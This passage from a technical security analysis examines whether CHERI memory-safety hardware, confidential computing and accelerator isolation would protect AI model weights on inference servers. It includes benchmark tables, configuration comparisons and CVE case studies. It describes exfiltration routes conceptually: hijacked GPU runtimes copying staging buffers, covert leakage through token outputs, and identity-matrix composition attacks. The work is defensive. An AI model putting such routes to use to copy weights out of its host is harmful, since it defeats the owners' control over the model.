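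The kernel has better prospects because several groups are already working on it. Edge reports that the pure-capability Linux system ran with musl, a small C library, but not yet with glibc, which most server distributions use. Randal and colleagues mention an early CHERI version of glibc for RISC-V. Davis plans to bring CHERI support into the main version of FreeBSD in time for FreeBSD 16, and the last set of patches is due by June 2027. At the end of January 2026, his kernel compiled for CHERI but nobody had tested it.

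There is little evidence about GPU drivers. In *Re: Status of the Panfrost driver*, a mailing-list message from August 2025, Marietto mentions importing CheriBSD's graphics driver code into FreeBSD for use with Panfrost, an open driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. CheriBSD evidently includes some open graphics code, but Mali GPUs are small chips for phones and similar devices, so their drivers are weak evidence of how hard it would be to convert a data-centre GPU's driver.

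### Fifteen teams and twelve months

The defence study is the broadest evidence on how porting goes for people outside the CHERI project. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory gave 15 teams from industry and universities access to Morello boards, along with funding for up to 12 months. Each team chose its own software, which had to be relevant to defence. The choices included drone middleware, a web stack, an operating system kernel and a Python interpreter. Faily then analysed the teams' final reports and identified six types of blocker:

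- Dependencies were missing, as with NumPy and SciPy, or belonged to open-source communities with other priorities.
- Knowledge was scarce. Guides were out of date or spread over several sites, and there were few realistic examples of compartments.
- Utilities that the teams normally relied on were missing or worked poorly. One team had to debug its compartments with print statements.
- Performance fell in some programs, including machine learning inference. One popular framework for calls between machines at times lost 35% of its throughput.
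- The platform was unstable. Processors reset themselves, and some drivers crashed the kernel.
- Technical debt in the old code came due. For example, the build tool CMake looked at the size of a pointer to decide whether a machine was 32-bit or 64-bit, and 128-bit pointers broke this test.

The code changes were mostly small. For one library of 216,650 lines, a team added ten lines to set up the compiler and changed another 39. But Faily warns that line counts don't reflect how long it takes to find the lines to change. In many cases the blockers forced a team to reduce the scope of its project.

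Some of these blockers would probably fade on a commercial product, since Morello was an experimental board and only one team had extensive experience of CHERI. But missing dependencies and old assumptions about pointers come with the software, and a machine learning host has plenty of both. The study also provides little evidence about security, because the teams mainly tested whether their programs still worked. Faily lists default compiler settings that favour compatibility over protection as a possible vulnerability, so a successfully ported program might still have had weaker protection than CHERI can provide.

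The port of the Chromium browser is perhaps a better guide to what a large company could do. Davis points out that the port took 18 person-months for over 40 million lines of code, and that Chromium's security team has about 100 full-time staff. If a machine learning framework had two million lines of C++ and needed changes at CRuby's rate, porting it would require editing about 1,540 lines. A leading AI company could easily make those changes. The greater burden would be repeating the tests for each new release and persuading the maintainers of hundreds of smaller packages to accept the changes.

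### What wider pointers do to performance

Operators might also leave software as legacy code because it runs faster. *Sweet or Sour CHERI* (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025) measured 20 C and C++ workloads on Morello, with up to three builds of each. The baseline was the hybrid build, which was ordinary 64-bit Arm code with integer pointers. The other two were a normal pure-capability build and a "benchmark" build that avoids one of Morello's flaws.

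Arm based Morello on an existing core, the Neoverse N1, and made few changes to it. The core's branch predictor predicts a jump's target but not the bounds the PCC will have afterwards. CTSRD-CHERI's *ABIs, code generation, and compilation* explains that later instructions that depend on the PCC must therefore wait, especially after calls between libraries. The benchmark build avoids the wait by keeping one wide PCC throughout the program and jumping to plain integer addresses. Pointers in memory are still 16 bytes, so the build gives an idea of how a better processor might perform. The build weakens control-flow protection, and the CHERI developers say that nobody should use it for security experiments, so an operator couldn't deploy it to recover the lost speed.

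The table gives the change in running time relative to the hybrid build. The last column gives capability loads as a share of all load instructions in the pure-capability build.

| Program | Benchmark build | Pure-capability build | Capability loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| lbm, a fluid simulation | −7.7% | −7.9% | 0.06% |
| llama.cpp, matrix multiplication | −1.4% | −1.3% | 0.10% |
| llama.cpp, text generation | +1.2% | +1.3% | 0.18% |
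| deepsjeng, a chess program | +9% | +17% | 28% |
| SQLite, a database | +55% | +61% | 50% |
| omnetpp, a network simulator | +74% | +87% | 61% |
| xalancbmk, an XML converter | +45% | +104% | 81% |
| QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter | Did not run correctly | +166% | 57% |

QuickJS took 59.87 seconds instead of 22.51, or 2.66 times as long. (The "1.65×" in the paper's abstract refers to the added time.) The language-model test took only six seconds longer than the hybrid build's 478 seconds. It used llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary processors, to process a 512-token prompt and generate 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model.

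The difference comes mostly from how much of a program's data is pointers. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 7 GB, and CHERI does not make them larger. If the program keeps 1,000 pointers to its weight arrays, wider pointers add only 8,000 bytes. A loop over an array can also load one capability into a register and use it for millions of reads.

An interpreter or a database stores many small objects that point to one another. For example, a tree node that holds two pointers and an 8-byte number takes 24 bytes in legacy code. In pure-capability code it needs 40 bytes, which the compiler pads to 48 to keep the next node's pointers aligned. The processor's caches then hold half as many nodes, so the processor waits for main memory more often. When QuickJS ran more than 18,000 short JavaScript programs, constantly creating and discarding objects,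 it used 55% more memory in pure-capability code than in legacy code.

Some of the slowdown is specific to Morello. Its store queues were sized for 64-bit values, so they fill up when a program writes many capabilities, and it has no capability version of a common multiply-and-add instruction. For the XML converter, the benchmark build removed more than half of the slowdown. Newer designs may do better. Edge reports a performance overhead of less than 5% for the X730 core, compared with the same core without CHERI, but this figure comes from Codasip, which designs the core. Pointer-heavy programs will still use more memory on any CHERI processor.

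The results also leave out programs that could not be built or that failed when they ran. One half of the SPEC CPU2017 benchmark suite, which supplied most of the workloads, has 23 programs:

- Nine compiled without reported faults.
- Five, including the GCC compiler, ran as hybrid code but faulted in both of the other builds.
- Seven contain Fortran, which the CHERI compiler did not support.
- Two failed over missing or incompatible header files.

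The faults could be real memory bugs or harmless coding practices that CHERI forbids, and someone with the source code would have to find out which. The lack of Fortran matters for numerical software because SciPy relies on LAPACK, a linear algebra library written mostly in Fortran. In the other half of the suite, Sun and colleagues had to replace OpenMP with hand-written threads. OpenMP is a standard way to spread loops over several cores, and PyTorch uses it for this when running on a CPU.

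The llama.cpp result probably understates the slowdown on a GPU server, where the GPU does the matrix multiplication and the CPU is left with Python, request scheduling and text processing, which are closer to QuickJS. But this CPU work usually takes only part of a request's time. If it took 5 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond request and slowed down as much as QuickJS did, the request would take about 108 milliseconds. The delay would be smaller if the CPU could do this work while the GPU was busy.

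An operator who needed those milliseconds would be most tempted to leave the interpreter and the request-handling code as legacy. These parts also have the most pointers for an attacker to corrupt, so the operator would lose protection where it probably matters most. For code that mainly reads large weight arrays, performance is hardly a reason to stay hybrid.

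## Where do plaintext weights sit, and which boundaries protect them?

A legacy component endangers the weights only if it can reach them, or the key that decrypts them, somewhere on their way to the GPU. A careful operator stores the weights encrypted, but the GPU needs them unencrypted to do its calculations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for large models. Something therefore has to decrypt the stored weights into *plaintext weights* every time the server starts.

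### From an encrypted file to GPU memory

Suppose the example server's 1 GiB of weights starts as an encrypted file in object storage, which Guo and Tomlinson call the backbone of AI data centres. A 32-byte data key decrypts the file. The operator stores this data key encrypted with a second key, which never leaves a separate key-management service. When the server starts, it copies the file to a local drive and sends the encrypted data key to the service, which returns it decrypted.

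An attacker who steals only the encrypted file gains little, though they could keep it in case the key leaks later. The key service is a better target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a cloud administrator's account, edits the service's access policy and uses the service to decrypt the weights. This attack involves no memory bug, so CHERI would not help.

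Where the plaintext first appears in memory depends on which code decrypts the file. If the kernel decrypts everything it reads from the drive, its file cache (the in-memory copies of recently read files) will contain plaintext. Any process with permission to read the file can then read the weights. If the server decrypts the file instead, the cache contains only ciphertext, and the plaintext first appears in the server's buffer at 0x40000000.

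The GPU usually can't copy from that buffer directly, because the kernel may move its pages. The GPU runtime therefore copies the weights, piece by piece, into a staging buffer whose pages the kernel has locked in place. The GPU then fetches each piece by DMA over PCIe, the bus that connects it to the CPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, note that analysers that record all traffic on this bus are common in the industry. On an ordinary server, they would record the weights in plaintext.

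Once all the weights are on the GPU, the server can erase its own copies, but the host can still get them back. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that administrators of an ordinary host can freely read and change GPU memory through address windows on the PCIe bus. The runtime can also make the GPU copy data back to the host, as it does to collect results.

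Weights return to the host for legitimate reasons too. Training software frequently saves checkpoints, copies of the current weights from which a failed run can resume. Crash dumps and debugging tools copy memory to disk, and RDMA can send weights directly to another machine. Guo and Tomlinson add that if GPU memory isn't cleared after a job, the next customer's job may be able to read what is left there.

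| Step | State of the weights | Who or what can read the weights or get the key |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | The key service, and anyone who can edit its policy |
| Decryption | Plaintext, with the key nearby | The decrypting code, everything else in its process, and the kernel, hypervisor and firmware |
| File cache | Plaintext only if the kernel decrypts | The kernel and the layers below it; any process that may read the file |
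| Server's memory | Plaintext | The server, every library in its process, authorised debuggers, and the kernel and the layers below it |
| Staging buffer | Plaintext | The GPU runtime and driver, the kernel and the layers below it, and the GPU |
| PCIe bus | Plaintext | Hardware attached to the bus |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Programs and firmware on the GPU; the runtime and driver, through copy commands; host administrators |
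| Checkpoints, dumps and transfers | Plaintext unless software encrypts them | Whatever writes, stores or receives them |

### Five ways to convert the host

The table below lists five configurations, from converting nothing to converting everything that runs on the CPU. The last column gives the outermost reliable boundary, which is the edge of the region where a single exploitable memory bug could expose the weights.

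| Configuration | Whose failure exposes the weights | Outermost reliable boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A CHERI processor with an unmodified legacy kernel and legacy applications | Anything in the server's process; the kernel, its drivers and any hypervisor | The edge of the host |
| 2. Pure-capability services over a legacy or hybrid kernel | The kernel, its drivers and any hypervisor; also the GPU runtime, if it is legacy | The edge of the host |
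| 3. A pure-capability kernel and services, with a legacy GPU runtime inside the server's process | The GPU runtime | The edge of the server's process |
| 4. As configuration 3, but with the runtime in its own process or compartment | The GPU runtime | The edge of the runtime's process or compartment |
| 5. Only pure-capability software on the CPU, with conventional devices | The GPU, and any other device that can reach the weights | The interface between the CPU and its devices |

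In all five rows, an attacker can also succeed by using an administrator's stolen password or exploiting a logic error in trusted software. Rows 3 and 4 hold only if the operator has also converted the boot firmware, any hypervisor and the vendor's in-kernel GPU driver. A legacy driver with access to all of kernel memory would move the boundary back to the edge of the host.

Even a pure-capability kernel is only relatively reliable, because it can still have many kinds of flaw. An attacker who already controls another process on the machine might find one.

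Configurations 1 and 2 have the same boundary but offer different protection. Configuration 2 makes it harder for an outsider to get in through the code that parses uploads, but it does little against someone who can already run code on the host.

### Configuration 3: the runtime inside the server's process

In Configuration 3, the GPU runtime is the only legacy code left, but with a full-range DDC it can read everything in the server's process, just as the decompression library could. One bug in the runtime that lets an attacker choose the address of a read could expose the weights, and the 32-byte data key if the server still has it in memory.

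If the operator narrowed the runtime's DDC, as with the decompression library, this would protect the data key and other users' files but not the weights, because the runtime, unlike the library, needs access to them. Suppose the runtime can reach only its own region, which includes a 64 MiB staging buffer that the server fills. All of the weights still pass through the buffer in 16 pieces, and a hijacked runtime can copy each piece as it arrives. After loading, it can also instruct the GPU to send back any part of the weights.

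How much the rest of configuration 3 achieves depends on what an outsider can send to the runtime. The server turns a text request into a list of tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model reads and writes, before passing it to the runtime. A 1,000-token prompt is 4,000 bytes of integers plus a length. This offers fewer ways to trigger a bug than a complicated file format, so converting the parser could stop many remote attacks even with a legacy runtime behind it.

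There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, nobody outside the vendor can properly inspect a closed runtime. Gu and colleagues studied six routes by which data moves between CPU and GPU, and marked the security of the CUDA route as unknown because its code is closed. Second, Python and PyTorch share the runtime's process and would probably remain legacy code too, so the converted part of the server might be quite small.

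### Configuration 4: the runtime on its own

In configuration 4, the server sends work to the runtime through shared memory or messages. The runtime can no longer read the server's other data, including the data key if decryption happens elsewhere. It needs the GPU driver and the shared memory but not the network, so the kernel can block its access to the network and most files. An attacker who takes over the runtime can still read the weights but cannot send them out directly.

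The server can also check what the runtime returns. If it accepts only token numbers from a vocabulary of 131,072, each number carries at most 17 bits, so a 1,000-token answer carries at most 2,125 bytes. An attacker who hid the weights in these answers would need about 505,000 answers to extract 1 GiB, and a large model can be hundreds of times bigger. This assumes there is no faster way out, such as a kernel bug or a network card that reads GPU memory directly.

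Configuration 4 can't keep the weights from the runtime. The operator could have a separate pure-capability program load them and give the runtime only their address in GPU memory. The runtime would then never touch a plaintext weight on the CPU, but it would still issue the GPU's copy commands. A command to fetch an answer differs from one to fetch part of the weights only in its address. The CPU's capabilities don't apply to GPU addresses, so they couldn't block the second command.

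Configuration 5 removes the legacy runtime, so an overflow in this configuration would fail a bounds check. The GPU still needs the plaintext weights, and CHERI does not protect its firmware or memory. The kernel and the administrators who control it still have authority over everything.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to prevent the host's kernel, hypervisor and administrators from reading the data, so that the owner of the weights doesn't have to trust them. The two main versions for server CPUs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, run the server in a protected virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never has. NVIDIA has extended this protection to its GPUs since the Hopper generation, but only in combination with one of these CPU technologies.

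Loading the weights then works roughly as follows:

1. The host starts the protected machine and assigns the GPU to it. The machine's GPU driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it.
2. The CPU and GPU each produce an attestation report, which is a signed record of the software they started with. A verifier checks both reports against known good values.
3. The key service then releases the data key, encrypted so that only this protected machine can use it.
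4. Software in the protected machine decrypts the weights in private memory, encrypts them again with a session key, and puts them in a shared "bounce buffer" that the host can read.
5. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it and stores the weights in a protected part of its own memory, where a hardware firewall blocks access from the host.

The host now sees ciphertext at every step. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected in the CPU, on the bus, in GPU memory and on the NVLink links between GPUs. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, but Hopper GPUs in the equivalent eight-GPU mode do not. Both generations disable the hardware debug port, restrict what the server's management controller can see, and encrypt any memory pages that move back from the GPU to the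 CPU.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that this protection reduces throughput by 1% to 7.5% for a model with 397 billion parameters on Blackwell Ultra GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the same protection across a whole rack for the newer Vera Rubin systems.

### What the owner still has to trust

Confidential computing removes the host's kernel, its hypervisor and most of its devices from the trusted computing base. The CPU and GPU hardware remain in it, along with their security firmware, the attestation and key services, and all the software inside the protected machine. That software includes the guest's kernel, the GPU driver, the GPU runtime, PyTorch and the server program.

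Gu and colleagues note that the protected machine holds all the code and data before they go to the GPU and fully controls the GPU, so compromising the machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The driver derives every session key from a secret it holds. On an H100, these keys include 32 for the GPU's copy engines.

So the legacy runtime that undermined configuration 3 is also inside the protected machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list bugs in the kernel, in PyTorch and in the code that parses models and user data as ways to compromise the machine. They also warn about the small client programs that talk to the key service and other servers. Because the host carries all of the machine's network traffic, an attacker who controls the host can pose as one of those servers and send malformed replies. A configuration mistake could also compromise the machine, for example if the key service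 releases keys to a machine started in debug mode, which the host can inspect.

The protection has had flaws. Gu and colleagues read an H100's entire 16 MB window of control registers and found that 1,042 of about 4.2 million fields still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what most of those fields do. The group also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not all the information about them. A hostile host could change the queue's read and write positions, which might let it repeat, reorder or drop commands.

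The CPU side can also fail. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An attacker with that secret could probably forge the reports that a key service relies on. Physical attacks on the memory bus have extracted attestation keys from Intel's TDX, and Intel (2025) considers such attacks out of scope for its technology.

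### An accelerator that denies its host access

In NVIDIA's design, plaintext weights still pass through CPU memory inside the protected machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator (the GPU or a similar chip) can obtain the decryption key. The CPU passes along encrypted weights that it can't read, so its software doesn't need to run inside a protected machine.

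This is close to what Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, require. SL5 is the highest of five security levels for model weights that the research organisation RAND defined in 2024, and it is meant to withstand the most capable states. The March 2026 text is a preliminary draft. For accelerators that handle the most sensitive models, it includes these rules:

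- The accelerator prevents the host from accessing memory that contains sensitive data, whether by DMA or any other route. The accelerator controls this setting, and the host cannot override it even with full privileges.
- The accelerator revokes the host's access *before* it decrypts incoming data, and finishes encrypting its output before it restores access.
- It keeps its keys in a dedicated secure element that the host cannot read.
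- It can prove its identity and configuration to a remote party without relying on the host. Accelerators that work together authenticate one another in the same way.
- It runs only signed code. This applies to its firmware and also to the *operators*, the small programs for steps such as matrix multiplication.

The order in the second rule matters because even a brief overlap between decryption and host access could give the host time to copy the weights. On a bus that carries 32 GB per second, the host could copy 1 GiB in about 34 milliseconds.

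NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short of this standard because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, its memory isolation and code verification depend on the protected machine on the CPU rather than on the accelerator. They point to a research prototype, *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), as a promising alternative. It changes the firmware of an existing AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 910A, so that the chip is the only hardware the model's owner has to trust.

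In Ascend-CC, the host copies an encrypted model and an encrypted prompt to the chip's memory and submits a job to run them. The chip's firmware first removes every mapping through which the host could reach that memory. It checks the job, decrypts the model and the prompt, and runs the model. It then encrypts the output with the user's key and gives the host access to that output alone. Commands for debugging and memory inspection stay blocked throughout.

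Dhar and colleagues measured slowdowns of 0.91% for a small language model and 0.028% for one with 8 billion parameters. The SL5 rules are therefore feasible without new silicon, at least on a chip whose maker is willing to change the firmware. The prototype doesn't address side channels, and its owner still has to trust Huawei's hardware and signing keys.

### Permitted operations that add up to a leak

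A host that sees only ciphertext still sends the accelerator its tasks. In ordinary use, the runtime on the host turns a model into a list of tasks, each specifying an operator, its inputs and where to write its output. Dhar and colleagues point out that a malicious host could give the model's address as the output address. It could also add a task that copies part of the weights into the results.

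Signed operators don't prevent this. Suppose a signed operator multiplies a layer's input *X* by a weight matrix *W* and returns *Y* = *XW*. If *X* is the identity matrix, then *Y* = *W*, so the host only needs to choose that input and have *Y* returned as the answer. Ascend-CC encrypts the answer for the user before it leaves the chip, so the attacker must also be a user, but on a public service that may require only an account.

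Thiergart and colleagues call these *composition attacks* and say that current commercial accelerators lack defences against them. The draft suggests two defences. In the first, which Ascend-CC uses, the model's owner computes a keyed checksum over the operators in their approved order. The chip recomputes it before decrypting the weights and stops if the host has added, removed or reordered any operators. A separate memory rule lets the host copy out only the encrypted final output.

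The other defence is to merge many operators into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak weights, alone or in combination. An AI company could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would probably have to repeat the verification whenever the model's structure changed.

### What capabilities on the CPU are still good for

If the accelerator enforces all of this, a hijacked host has no plaintext to steal, so there is much less reason to use CHERI on the host. The case for CHERI is stronger with today's commercial GPUs. The software in the protected machine has to be trustworthy, and configurations 1 to 5 apply to it as they do to the host, with the guest's kernel in place of the host's.

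The client for the key service, for example, handles the data key and parses replies that a hostile host may have written. In pure-capability code, a reply that made the client read past the end of a buffer would crash it instead of leaking the key stored nearby. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise operators to keep third-party code in the protected machine to a minimum, which would also leave less code to convert. The vendor's runtime would remain, so the operator should isolate it as in configuration 4.

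Nobody sells a processor that combines CHERI with protected virtual machines. Anyone designing one would have to make sure that the memory encryption also covers the tags. Otherwise a hostile hypervisor might be able to forge capabilities inside the protected machine by setting their tags.

A key service could benefit sooner than a GPU server because it is a fairly small program, and the operator could convert all of it without waiting for a GPU vendor. Capabilities would not correct a bad policy, though. If the operator retires a flawed version of the protected machine's software but forgets to withdraw that version's access to the key, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and decrypt the weights.

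CHERI could also limit which jobs a server can run on the accelerator, though this use is less certain. An operator could put the code that submits tasks to the accelerator into its own pure-capability compartment and make it the only code with a capability to the command queue. The rest of the server would get a sealed capability to a single entry point, which runs an approved model on a given input. An attacker who took over the web-facing part of the server could start approved jobs but could not write new task lists.

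The compartment would still have to compare each job with a list of approved ones, because capabilities check where an access goes, not what a calculation reveals. Every access in the identity-matrix attack is within bounds. An attacker who controls the kernel could also bypass the compartment and write directly to the command queue. Only a check inside the accelerator would help against such an attacker.

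## Which known attacks on such hosts would each configuration have stopped?

Several research groups have reviewed past vulnerabilities and judged whether CHERI would have blocked each one. Their results depend heavily on which software they studied and how much of CHERI's protection they assumed was switched on.

### Microsoft's count for 2019

In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) assessed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities that Microsoft received in 2019 against revision 7 of the CHERI architecture. Their test environment was CheriBSD running in an emulator. They concluded that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have reliably blocked at least two thirds of them.

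The "other mitigations" make up a good part of that total. Gülmez, Englund and colleagues (2024), in *Mon CHÉRI*, break the result down:

| Protection | Share of the 2019 vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| CHERI in its default configuration | 31% |
| Revocation of capabilities to freed memory | 24% more |
| Protection against reading uninitialised memory | At least 12% more |

CHERI does not provide the protection in the last row. A program that reads a buffer before writing to it can get old data, and every bounds check will pass. Watson and colleagues explain that compilers and allocators can prevent this by clearing memory, and that analyses such as Microsoft's assumed they would. CHERI itself therefore accounts for about 55%, or 31% on a system without revocation.

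Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) gives two other figures for the same analysis, around 43% for pure-capability code with existing mitigations and almost 70% once CHERI also protects freed heap memory. These fit the breakdown, since 31% plus 12% is 43%, and adding 24% gives 67%.

These figures all assume pure-capability code. Suppose a host has 100 vulnerabilities in the 2019 mix, and 40 of them are in components that stayed legacy with a full-range DDC. Even with revocation, CHERI would block none of those 40 and about 33 of the other 60. In configuration 1, it would block none of the 100.

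### What the 70% figure measures

Microsoft has also reported that about 70% of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018 involved memory safety. Arguments for CHERI often cite this figure, which is easy to confuse with the "almost 70%" above. It covers only one vendor and counts vulnerabilities, not attacks that CHERI would have prevented.

If 70% of a vendor's vulnerabilities involve memory safety and CHERI with its companion mitigations blocks 67% of those, it blocks about 47% of the total. Default CHERI alone would block about 22%. These estimates are approximate because the share of vulnerabilities that involve memory safety and the share of those that CHERI blocks come from different years.

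UKRI (2025), the British research funder, is less careful in its review of the programme behind Morello. Its headline claim is that recompiling for CHERI would allow 100% of historically reported memory-safety vulnerabilities to be mitigated, but the text beneath gives a range of 70% to 100%, depending on the software package.

The share of vulnerabilities that involve memory safety also varies a good deal. On Android it fell from 76% to 24% between 2019 and 2024, after Google deployed mitigations. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) found only 92 memory-safety cases among 1,448 database CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), or 6.4%.

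The database figure is probably a little low, because Meignan--Masson and colleagues had a language model classify each report three times and counted only those on which all three runs agreed. They present the results as estimates because nobody checked the classifications against known answers. Still, memory-safety CVEs can evidently make up a far smaller share of the total for a program written in C or C++ than they did for Microsoft's products.

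No comparable count seems to exist for machine learning hosts. Their Python code probably has more logic errors and unsafe file loading, while their drivers and native libraries have more memory errors, so a single percentage for the whole machine would not be very informative.

### How the answer changes with the software

A study of desktop software shows this variation within a single system. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021) reports that CHERI would have substantially mitigated 73.8% of five years of security advisories and patches. The study covered part of an open-source desktop, and unlike Microsoft's it also counted vulnerabilities that compartments would have contained. The rates fell towards the top of the software stack:

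| Software | Mitigated |
|---|---|
| Supporting libraries, such as giflib for GIF images | 100% |
| X11, the basic window system | 90% of vulnerabilities |
| Qt, an application framework | 82% of security notices |
| KDE, the desktop and its applications | 43% of security advisories |

An inference server's image decoders resemble giflib, and its request handling is probably closer to KDE. CHERI can't affect some errors, such as the study's example of an email program that fails to encrypt a message after the user has asked it to.

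Slides from BSDCan (2026) describe another image library vulnerability, this one in code for the WebP format. It allowed remote code execution in Chrome, and years of automated testing had not found it. CHERI would have blocked it without any change to the library's source. A server that accepts images from users could well contain the same library.

CHERI's protection of drivers depends heavily on revocation. In their kernel study, Li and colleagues compared CHERI with Rust on 234 vulnerabilities in Linux device drivers. Rewriting the drivers in Rust would have blocked 84%. CHERI would have blocked 70% with revocation but only 38% without it, and no CHERI kernel has revocation yet. Race conditions, in which two threads use the same object at once, explain part of the difference between the two CHERI figures, because they often lead to the use of freed memory.

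The same problem came up when researchers ran the nginx web server on CHERI with 14 test vulnerabilities. These came from a US government contest for AI bug-finding tools, so nobody had chosen them with CHERI in mind. The blog roundofthree notes that the heap use-after-free bugs did not cause a fault on their own. Revocation would defeat an attack that depends on the allocator reusing the freed block, but some attacks might work without reuse, so each of these bugs needs its own analysis.

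### Seven vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026

The following cases come from different parts of a machine learning host. They are a varied sample and yield no overall rate.

- **CVE-2025-23310** was a stack buffer overflow in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which is unrelated to the Triton compiler. An attacker could trigger it with specially crafted input.
- **CVE-2025-53630** was in llama.cpp's parser for GGUF, a common file format for models. A calculation of sizes could overflow, after which the parser read and wrote outside a heap buffer.
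- **CVE-2025-62164** affected vLLM, an open-source inference server. Users could send *prompt embeddings*, which are lists of numbers in place of text, and a malformed one could make PyTorch write outside a buffer.
- **CVE-2025-21968** was a use of freed memory in the Linux driver for AMD GPUs. The driver destroyed a queue without first cancelling a delayed task on it.
- **CVE-2026-4747** was a stack buffer overflow in FreeBSD's kernel, in code that authenticates remote procedure calls. The network file system NFS can use this code. A remote attacker could run code in the kernel.
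- **CVE-2025-32434** was in PyTorch's function for loading saved models. The file format can include instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can run arbitrary code. A "weights only" setting was supposed to prevent this, but a malicious file could run code anyway.
- **CVE-2025-23266** was in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. Some of the programs that set up a container let an attacker run code with elevated permissions on the host.

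The table shows the probable outcome in each configuration. "Crash" means the processor faults before the attacker can corrupt or read anything. "Stopped" means the attack fails and the service keeps running, and "contained" means the attacker gets in but reaches less than before. Except for the FreeBSD case, these outcomes are inferences from the type of flaw, because nobody seems to have tested the attacks on CHERI.

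| Vulnerability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23310, Triton server | Unaffected | Crash | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| CVE-2025-53630, llama.cpp | Unaffected | Crash | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| CVE-2025-62164, vLLM and PyTorch | Unaffected | Crash if PyTorch is converted | Crash if PyTorch is converted | Crash | Crash |
| CVE-2025-21968, AMD driver | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected without revocation | Unaffected without revocation | Unaffected without revocation |
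| CVE-2026-4747, FreeBSD kernel | Unaffected | Unaffected | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| CVE-2025-32434, PyTorch loading | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| CVE-2025-23266, Container Toolkit | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The outcome of the vLLM case depends the most on how an operator carries out the conversion. The faulty write happens in PyTorch's native code, and it succeeds if PyTorch stays legacy to match the vendor's GPU runtime. Configuration 4 removes the need to match a legacy runtime, so PyTorch can be converted, and the write then fails its bounds check.

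The llama.cpp result assumes that each buffer's capability has tight bounds, which a program with its own unadapted allocator would not provide.

Li and colleagues list the AMD driver flaw among those whose outcome would change with revocation. The faulty code handles copy protection for displays, so a server with no monitor attached might never run it.

None of the seven is in the GPU runtime, which is why configurations 3 and 4 look so similar in the table. Configuration 3 would not stop an attack that used a memory bug in the runtime. Configuration 4 would contain the attack but not keep it from the weights, and configuration 5 would probably turn it into a crash.

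### A crash in place of a takeover

The FreeBSD case has test results. A Cambridge researcher studied the public exploits and reproduced their first step, the overflow, on CheriBSD (Davis, 2026, *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*). The processor raised a bounds fault before the overflow could corrupt any memory. Davis says this lowers the vulnerability's severity only from critical to high, because an attacker can still force the machine to restart.

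Whether a crash counts as mitigation depends on what the operator wants to protect. If the goal is to keep weights secret, a crash is nearly as good as stopping the attack, provided that crash dumps are off or encrypted. Otherwise an attacker could make the server write plaintext weights to disk. For a company that sells access to a model, a request that reliably crashes a server is still a serious problem.

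Software can't easily recover from such a fault. Microsoft warns that error-recovery code has often been vulnerable, so the only safe response is probably to kill the faulting component. If that component is a small compartment, the rest of the server can keep running. A fault in the kernel brings down the whole machine, though Davis mentions research into letting only the faulty subsystem fail.

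### Why the loading and container flaws are unaffected

A malicious model file can run an attacker's code without corrupting memory, because the Python interpreter carries out the instructions in the file using valid capabilities throughout. Converting the interpreter to pure-capability code would make it memory-safe but would not stop this attack. The attacker's code would still have all the access of the process that loaded the file, which could include another model's weights.

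An operator could contain the attack by loading untrusted files in a separate process with no access to anything valuable. This works on conventional hardware too. A file format that stores only numbers and their dimensions removes the problem more directly, but its parser can still have memory bugs, as the llama.cpp case shows.

The container flaw is a permissions mistake in which highly privileged setup programs rely on something that the container's author controls. The hardware cannot detect that a privileged program should have refused a request.

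Capabilities can help with permission errors if software uses them for more than memory. CHERIoT (2026) reviews the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness and explains that a program on its platform must present a capability to open a network connection. If the programmer forgets to grant it, the program fails instead of running with too much access. According to the same review, Capsicum, a system for FreeBSD, eliminates a common class of file-path attacks in a similar way. But developers would have to redesign the container tools around such interfaces, whereas the benefits in the table require mostly recompilation.

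### Attacks on fully converted code

Even in configuration 5, an attacker may find a memory bug that CHERI does not block. In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, a talk that followed Microsoft's analysis, Joly and Amar (2021) attacked a pure-capability build of the JavaScriptCore engine. They planted a bug that let a script keep using stack memory after it should have lost access. They couldn't forge capabilities, but they could copy genuine ones the engine had left on the stack. They followed these to other capabilities and eventually got the engine to run a system command.

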